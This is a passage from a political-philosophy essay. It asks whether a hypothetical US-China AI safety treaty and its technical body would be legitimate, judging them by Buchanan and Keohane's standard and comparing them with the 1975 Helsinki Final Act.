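The technical body would be accountable to the Council and its members. The Council could dismiss the body's Director-General at any time, and its members would pay the body's regular budget. The Director-General would serve at most two four-year terms. Buchanan and Keohane describe a similar arrangement at the World Bank, which has traditionally answered to its biggest donors. They argue that an institution can be highly accountable and still answer to the wrong people.

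Their remedy is to involve outsiders. Journalists, independent scientists and campaign groups each learn part of what an institution is doing, and its officials behave better because they never know when someone will combine these findings. National parliaments can then use what the outsiders learn. If an institution refuses to release what its critics need, people may fairly suspect the worst, as a buyer would if a used-car dealer refused to let a mechanic look at the engine.

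Some secrecy about AI is easier to justify than the car dealer's. If the Director-General lowered the training limit because of a more efficient training method, and published the method to justify the decision, everyone would learn how to get round the old limit. Buchanan and Keohane favour a very strong presumption of openness, partly because they think better public discussion can correct the harm from too much openness. That is true of a misleading statistic, but discussion wouldn't make people forget a dangerous method.

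They allow that a good enough reason can override the presumption, and the need to keep such a method secret would qualify. But the draft permits secrecy about much more. Officials from member countries "may" learn which tests the technical body has run on a model, and the body "may" give them a summary of the results. The Director-General may release detailed information to members or the public if it seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The technical body could publish a great deal that wouldn't help anyone build AI, such as how many training runs it refused, which inspections the Council vetoed, and how often its predictions about new models were correct. As Scher and colleagues point out, the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes regular reports while protecting industrial secrets.

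The ban on teaching or publishing prohibited research would also silence some of the critics who could best judge the technical body. A scientist who thought the limit was needlessly low might have to study forbidden methods to prove it. Researchers could ask the body to change which research is banned, but the body itself would decide. The draft protects whistleblowers who go to the treaty's own bodies or to a member government, but not those who go to a newspaper. It covers reports of treaty breaches and other serious risks of extinction, but not, for example, a report that a Director-General did favours for one country's companies.

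The used-car example suggests a partial remedy, since a buyer who doesn't understand engines can choose a mechanic he trusts. Similarly, countries without a Council seat could nominate scientists to examine the secret evidence under oath and report publicly on whether it supported the decision. Outsiders would still have to rely on these scientists, so the process would be less open than Buchanan and Keohane want. The technical body fails the test of openness as drafted, but with such a panel it might come close enough to passing.

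### Criticisms of the standard itself

In *Just International Normative Structure*, Choe (2012) argues that Buchanan and Keohane leave out important parts of a fair procedure. Laws against predatory lending and discrimination protect a poor customer who borrows from a local bank in the United States, but nothing comparable protects a poor country that borrows from the World Bank. Choe would therefore require fair dealing and impartial review.

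This objection applies to the draft. If the technical body refused a Brazilian company permission for a training run, Brazil could complain to the Council, but no independent court would hear the case. If the complaint were about the United States or China, that country would help judge the case against it. Buchanan and Keohane could reply that a body without integrity would handle such complaints badly and so lose legitimacy. But requiring an impartial tribunal from the start would be simpler and safer.

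Choe also complains that the standard has drifted from legitimacy towards good governance and sets no clear threshold. The draft's bodies do well on benefit, have mixed results on rights and integrity, and do poorly on consent and openness. The standard has no formula for combining these results. Buchanan and Keohane chose not to provide one because global institutions are new and people are still working out what to expect of them. Omitting a formula is reasonable for a reformer who wants to know what to fix, but less helpful to a government that has to decide quickly whether it must obey an emergency order.

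Karlsson Schaffer argues that Buchanan and Keohane mistake political disagreement for a lack of knowledge, and so try to resolve conflicts of interest with information. Better tests might show how dangerous a new model is, but they could not determine how much economic growth Brazil should give up for a small reduction in risk. He adds that accountability requires punishment as well as discussion. Buchanan and Keohane's definition does include penalties, which they expect national parliaments to impose. Under the draft, however, no parliament outside the two Council countries could do much to punish the Director-General.

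The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who commented on Keohane's lecture, agreed with most of it but noted that Keohane starts from liberal democratic theory alone. Scharpf thought people were entitled to use their own standards to judge global institutions, because those institutions claim authority over their governments. China could make the same argument, and it would be unlikely to choose a standard that gives special weight to the consent of democracies.

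The two standards might lead to the same objection to the draft's Council, though. China's Global AI Governance Initiative calls for equality between countries, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty that two great powers can amend by themselves. A liberal democrat and a Chinese diplomat could object to the same clause, one on behalf of Dutch voters and the other on behalf of sovereign states.

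### How much of the moral content survival supplies

The purpose of survival meets part of what Buchanan and Keohane require. Saving other people's lives is a moral reason to support an institution, and Buchanan and Keohane include physical security in their short list of basic rights. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of the good they do, even if they are neither democratic nor created by a free and fair agreement. If he is right, the technical body could have some claim to obedience from the day it began to reduce the danger.

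But the two imaginary treaties have the same purpose and the same limits, and differ only in who sits on the Council. If one has a better claim to rule, the difference must come from something other than survival. The danger does not determine who should set the limits, how to share the burdens fairly, or where a country should take a complaint. The draft's bodies would need to answer those questions in ways that people outside Washington and Beijing have moral reasons to accept.

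An emergency might excuse some of the governing bodies' faults for a time. If an AI system had just escaped and only the United States and China could act quickly, the alternative would be grim enough for Buchanan and Keohane's exception to apply. But the exception depends on the institution having the means and the will to correct its faults, and the case for it would weaken each year as better arrangements became possible. The draft allows the Council to admit more members, but only if both the United States and China agree to share their power.

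## The Helsinki Final Act: whether a pact legitimises its signatories

Buchanan and Keohane argued that an illegitimate government has no legitimacy to pass on to the institutions it joins. Such a government might still gain legitimacy by joining. In 1975 many Americans feared that President Ford would give the Soviet Union a kind of moral approval by signing the Helsinki Final Act. A critic of today's AI agreements with China could have the same fear.

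### What each side got

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) opened in Helsinki in July 1973. On 1 August 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states and 31 others signed the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975). It was partly a survival pact. To reduce the danger of war through "misunderstanding or miscalculation", the signatories agreed to give three weeks' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops.

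Moscow first proposed a conference on European security in 1954. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wanted other governments to accept the borders that the Second World War had left. He obtained promises to treat all frontiers in Europe as inviolable, to stay out of other states' internal affairs and to respect each state's choice of political system. But Western negotiators insisted that states could still change their frontiers peacefully and by agreement, which left room for Germany to reunite.

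The signatories also promised to respect human rights, including freedom of thought and religion, and confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". They gave all ten principles equal weight, so neither human rights nor non-intervention took priority. The Final Act was not a treaty, but each government had to publish the text at home and make it known as widely as possible.

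According to the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point*, Moscow accepted the language on human rights in exchange for the language on territory. The human rights language might well have proved as empty as Stalin's promises about liberated Europe at Yalta in 1945. The historian Michael Cotey Morgan defended his history of the negotiations, *The Final Act* (2018), in a 2020 H-Diplo roundtable. He wrote that Brezhnev and his supporters took a calculated risk because they expected state sovereignty to shield them from the parts of the pact they disliked.

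### The charge that signing approved Soviet rule

Many Americans thought Brezhnev had won. Snyder's *Jerry, Don't Go* takes its title from a Wall Street Journal editorial addressed to President Gerald Ford. It reports that a sample of White House mail contained 558 letters against the agreement and 32 in favour. Ronald Reagan, who would soon challenge Ford for the Republican nomination, said Ford's trip to Helsinki put "our stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations".

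George Ball, who had been under secretary of state in the 1960s, made a subtler objection. He accepted that the West had to live with Soviet power rather than start a world war over Prague, but he did not want it to honour that power or, as he put it, "to drink toasts to the division of Europe".

Some critics also wrongly believed that the agreement recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. On 25 July Ford told a group of ethnic leaders and members of Congress that the United States had never recognised the annexation and would not do so at Helsinki. The next day he left a similar sentence out of his farewell speech because Henry Kissinger, his secretary of state, thought it would insult the Soviets. Reporters had already seen the draft, and the omission caused a new row. The omission alone made people doubt American policy, even though the policy had not changed.

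### Activists who quoted the text

According to the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016), Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told the Soviet leadership in December 1975 that the country had 860 political prisoners. He also reported that 63,108 people had received "prophylactic treatment", mostly official warnings, between 1971 and 1974. He concluded that the authorities would have to go on jailing dissidents despite foreign attention.

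The following May, the physicist Yuri Orlov founded the Moscow Helsinki Group in the flat of Andrei Sakharov, a fellow physicist and dissident. Its members collected evidence that the Soviet government was breaking its promises on human rights. Activists formed similar groups in Ukraine and Lithuania that November, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *Stopping Helsinki Groups (5 Jan 1977*, 22-A)* (2018). While Ford's critics worried that he had recognised the Kremlin, the KGB complained that the Moscow group was casting doubt on Soviet sincerity and worried that it might win the official recognition it sought from the United States.

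In Czechoslovakia, about 240 people signed Charter 77 in January 1977, asking their government to honour the rights it had endorsed at Helsinki and in two UN covenants. The Center for History and New Media links the Charter to a wider dissident movement that the Final Act encouraged. The government responded with dismissals, interrogations and arrests. Jan Patočka, a philosopher and Charter spokesman, died that March after long questioning, and the playwright Václav Havel went to prison in 1979.

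In 1978 a Moscow court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. By 1985 the CIA judged that the Soviet authorities had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity. In 1990, when Gorbachev was loosening the system, the Russian republic's highest court annulled Orlov's conviction. It found that he had criticised officials for failing to comply with international human rights agreements, and that this criticism was not a crime.

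### How much the agreement weakened communist rule

Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the human rights norms contributed directly to the end of communism by giving opposition movements a common platform. Snyder stresses the later review meetings and the international network of activists who used them. Morgan denies that the agreement caused the end of the Cold War, but thinks it encouraged reformers, persuaded some communist leaders to relax controls and supplied principles for the peace that followed.

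Others doubt even this. historyned.blog's *40 Years Later* (2015) points out that communist states had recognised human rights before 1975, so the promise was less new than it seems. In the H-Diplo discussion, Gottfried Niedhart asked whether Gorbachev acted because of Western ideas or simply because his economy was failing and his empire cost too much. Vladislav Zubok called Gorbachev's leadership "the strangest accident in Soviet history".

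The years before 1985 support the sceptics, since the police could mostly silence people who quoted the Final Act. One exception came in 1984, when East Germany approved tens of thousands of applications to emigrate, partly, Morgan thinks, because it felt bound by what it had signed. But the promises had their largest effect after Gorbachev decided to take them seriously, and Morgan concedes that Gorbachev might have pursued the same policies without them.

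### Three things a signature might give

Suppose a head teacher agrees with the leader of a local gang that nobody will bring knives into the school. She treats him as someone who can make a promise and see that his followers keep it. They may be impressed that she had to negotiate with him, but he still has no right to give orders to the other pupils.

A government that signs an agreement gains recognition as a treaty partner. It may also gain prestige at home, which can grow into sociological legitimacy. Signing does not settle whether the government has a moral right to rule.

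The Soviet Union hardly needed recognition in 1975, since the United States had recognised it in 1933, but it did want prestige. Pravda, the party newspaper, presented the Final Act as the culmination of the Enlightenment's search for perpetual peace, and the Soviet constitution of 1977 reproduced the Act's ten principles. Morgan thinks the Kremlin relied heavily on it to strengthen its standing at home. On the question of the government's right to rule, Orlov's group used the same text to argue that the government was wronging its own citizens. Reagan was therefore right that the Kremlin would exploit the ceremony, but mistaken if he thought an American signature could make Soviet rule more rightful.

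### Whether agreements make rulers more popular

Iran offers a fairly close parallel. In 2015 its government made a nuclear agreement with the United States and five other powers. Soon afterwards, pollsters working with the University of Maryland telephoned about 1,000 Iranians and found that roughly three-quarters approved of it. By mid-2016 fewer than two-thirds did, and the share with a very favourable view of President Hassan Rouhani had fallen from about 60 per cent to about 40. Most people said their living conditions had not improved. The polls cannot show how much the agreement had raised Rouhani's standing, and some people may have been afraid to answer honestly. But they suggest that prestige fades when people see no benefit, which is a problem for a pact against AI catastrophe because people cannot see a catastrophe it has prevented.

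Experiments can isolate causes better. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents to judge hypothetical concessions in a dispute over islands. Respondents were more likely to approve if their government appealed to China's peaceful identity or accepted UN mediation. FREE Policy Briefs' *Do Election Results Shape Legitimacy Perceptions in Autocracy?* (2026) reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample of Russian voters. News of high turnout raised trust in the government and news of low turnout reduced it, mainly among people who already supported the government or believed that elections were honest. That experiment was about elections, but good news from a summit might likewise impress mainly people who already support the government.

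Agreements can also help rulers without making them more popular. James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff (2011) compared authoritarian governments that had signed the UN Convention Against Torture with those that had not, and found that the signatories stayed in power longer. They argue that a government which signs and goes on torturing shows its opponents how far it will go. Matt Malis and Alastair Smith (2021) found that leaders were less likely to lose office after meeting the American president, and suggested that visible foreign support deters rivals. In both cases a ruler gains security because opponents are discouraged, which is not evidence that anyone thinks the ruler has a right to rule.

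### Williams on what a state owes each subject

The English philosopher Bernard Williams offered a standard for that right which, like a survival pact, begins with safety. *Realism and Moralism in Political Theory*, an essay published in 2005 after his death, describes the first political question as how to secure "order, protection, safety, trust, and the conditions of cooperation". It comes first because people need some answer to it before they can settle, or even raise, any other political question. They also have to keep answering it, since order can break down at any time.

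Providing order is necessary for legitimacy but does not guarantee it. A state must also offer a justification of its power to each person it rules, a requirement Williams called the basic legitimation demand. In his example, the Spartans subjugated the helots, formally declared war on them every year, and kept them in order by force alone. Williams thought this was closer to war than to politics, and that politics exists to replace such situations.

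Williams added that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power being justified produced it. What makes sense as a justification also varies with history. Few people today would obey a king because God had chosen him, and Williams thought that under modern conditions only a broadly liberal state could usually meet the demand. He argued that the demand didn't import a moral theory from outside politics, because a ruler who claims authority, and doesn't just use force, already owes his subjects an explanation.

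### "We keep you safe from AI"

Suppose the Chinese government told its citizens that it deserved to rule because its pact with Washington protected them from an AI catastrophe. This would be the right kind of reason to start with, because it answers Williams's first question and applies even to a dissident, who would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else.

But the pact would protect people in Shanghai partly because the United States restrained its own laboratories, and nobody thinks this gives Washington a right to govern Shanghai. A different Chinese government could also have signed the pact. This protection is therefore a reason to want some government that keeps the agreement, not a reason to accept the current one.

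The justification would also cover only the powers that the pact requires. A government could use it to defend inspections to the owner of a data centre, but not to defend detention to someone in Xinjiang whom its own AI had helped to detain. If officials hid accidents from the public, the public's gratitude for its safety would count for little under Williams's rule about acceptance.

China's leaders have already tried a justification of this kind. From 2020 they pointed to the country's low number of COVID deaths as evidence that their system protected life better than Western ones. Many people seem to have agreed. In November 2022 a fire killed ten people in a block of flats in Urumqi, which had been under lockdown for more than three months. Many Chinese believed that the controls had stopped residents from escaping, though officials denied it. Protesters in several cities held up blank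 sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to resign. The government dropped most of its controls within weeks. Its claim to keep people safe had been persuasive, but only while people thought the controls were less dangerous than the disease.

An American government would face the same limits. Voters might thank a president for preventing a disaster, but he could not use that as a reason to cancel the next election.

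### Margalit on rotten compromises

Even if a pact cannot make a government legitimate, it might help an illegitimate one survive. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit asks when that makes an agreement unacceptable. He defends compromise in general and thinks people should often accept some injustice for the sake of peace. But he rules out rotten compromises whatever the consequences. A compromise is rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one that rests on cruelty and humiliation and does not treat human beings as human.

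Margalit accepts some agreements with cruel governments. He defends the wartime alliance with Stalin, because Hitler rejected the idea of a shared humanity and so attacked morality itself. But he condemns the agreement at Yalta under which Britain and the United States sent Soviet citizens back, many by force, to Stalin's camps, because in doing so the two countries took part in the cruelty themselves.

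By this standard, Helsinki was probably acceptable. Brezhnev's government was cruel to dissidents and gained some prestige from the agreement. But the West did not hand anyone over, and obtained a text that the government's victims could use. An agreement to limit AI training and report accidents would be acceptable for similar reasons. It would become rotten if the United States bought China's cooperation by supplying surveillance systems for Xinjiang, or by sending back an engineer who had fled after revealing a secret training run.

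An absolute ban is hard to defend, however, when the alternative might be human extinction. Refusing to send the engineer back would also risk her life, along with everyone else's. Margalit was weighing cruelty against peace, and people who lose a war can usually hope to rebuild. But the claim that only a rotten compromise can save humanity is a prediction, and officials can easily exaggerate it. A negotiator would have good reason to look for another concession first.

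### Rawls on equal standing

Rawls considered which governments deserve to be treated as equals, and not merely dealt with. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that liberal societies should accept some non-liberal ones as full members in good standing of a society of peoples. He called these societies decent, and gave them two main conditions:

- A decent people has no aggressive aims and pursues its ends through trade and diplomacy.
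- Its legal system secures basic human rights for everyone, including life, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. Its laws impose real moral duties, and its judges and officials sincerely believe that the law serves a common idea of justice.

A society that Rawls would call decent need not hold competitive elections, but it must consult its people through groups that represent them. People must be able to object, and officials must give them a serious answer. Rawls imagined a Muslim country called Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but members of other faiths can worship freely and are heard.

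The Soviet Union of 1975 failed this test. It had invaded Czechoslovakia seven years earlier and imprisoned people for their opinions. China's leaders say that their congresses and advisory bodies consult the public, which sounds a little like Kazanistan. But Liu Xiaobo, who helped to write Charter 08, a Chinese petition modelled on Charter 77, received an eleven-year sentence and died in 2017 while still a prisoner. A country that answers a petition in this way is not decent in Rawls's sense. (Rawls did not think democracies were always better neighbours. He criticised the United States for helping to overturn elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran.)

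None of this would rule out a survival pact. In his 1993 essay "The Law of Peoples", Rawls thought that law-abiding societies could at best reach a modus vivendi with expansionist outlaw regimes. On his view, the United States could therefore make an agreement with a government that failed his test, as long as it did not treat the agreement as proof that the government had passed. The Helsinki signatories blurred the distinction between making an agreement with a government and accepting it as legitimate when they promised to respect each other's "sovereign equality and individuality" whatever their political systems.

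### How the governments presented Shenzhen

Official accounts of the 2026 summits say more about the leaders and their relationship than about AI. In Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi says he and Trump explored the right way for two major countries to get along, and that people in both countries and the rest of the world welcomed the result. The report mentions AI in one sentence, after drugs, illegal immigrants and online fraud. It also quotes Trump as saying the United States does not support Taiwan independence, words the State Department had removed from its website in February 2025. Xinhua's Russian version adds that Trump said his friendship with Xi was growing stronger.

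The three-way meeting with Putin received similar treatment. Xinhua's *Xi says China-Russia-U.S. Shenzhen Summit of groundbreaking significance* (2026) contains little beyond that judgment and the names of the three men.

The White House also used the summits to add to Trump's prestige. The titles of its fact sheets on the May and September summits both begin with his name, and the first credits him with "Historic Deals". In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reports that Trump spoke there of a "very special relationship" with Xi, and that the two men held hands and briefly hugged. Ball's complaint about drinking toasts would apply to this display, and officials could have set up an AI incident channel without it.

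The two leaders do not benefit equally. American newspapers can mock a president's summit, as they did in 1975, and Ford lost the next election partly because of Helsinki. Xi faces no such press, but a claim of success in Xinhua shows only what the government wants people to believe, not whether they believe it.

### Whether a narrow pact can avoid conferring standing

Defenders of a narrow survival pact can say that it confers no moral standing on its signatories. Governments often deal with people they disapprove of. An article common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 sets minimum rules for civil wars, encourages the two sides to agree on more, and provides that none of this affects their legal status. Such disclaimers can also last. The United States continued to refuse to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states for 16 years after Helsinki, until the three countries regained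 their independence. A treaty also binds the state, not just the party governing it. Russia took over the Soviet Union's treaties after the Communist Party fell, and a democratic China would presumably inherit an AI pact too.

The opposing claim is that no pact can be neutral about its signatories' legitimacy. American negotiators treat Xi as speaking for 1.4 billion people who never had a chance to vote him out. If he accepts a given risk of disaster on their behalf, and Washington treats his consent as theirs, it has treated him as their representative, which the head teacher never does with the gang leader.

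The argument that a pact legitimises its signatories is persuasive for some agreements. If Xi gave up his citizens' right to compensation for an American AI accident, the bargain would make sense only if he was entitled to give it up. But if he promised to restrain Chinese laboratories, Washington would need to know that he could keep the promise, which he could do whether or not he had a right to rule.

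Any pact, even one made only for survival, gives its signatories the moral standing to complain if another party breaks it. If the United States secretly exceeded a training limit it had agreed to, Beijing could fairly complain that it had been cheated, however badly it treated its own citizens. But this standing does not make a government's rule over its citizens more legitimate.

Prestige is harder to control, and a narrow pact has a disadvantage here. The Soviet government had to publish promises that Orlov could quote against it. A pact that covered only AI would give Xi a summit to celebrate without giving Chinese dissidents anything to quote. Brezhnev accepted a list of human rights because he badly wanted the borders recognised and thought the risk was small. China's leaders have studied the Soviet collapse closely and would be unlikely to take the same risk by adding such a list to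 an AI pact.

They might accept a more modest clause, in which both governments promise to publish the whole pact at home and to protect anyone who reports a concealed AI accident. This would directly serve survival, so it would be harder to dismiss as interference. An engineer in Hangzhou who was arrested for reporting an accident could cite the clause at her trial. She might go to prison anyway, as Orlov did, but the United States could then object that China had breached the pact itself.
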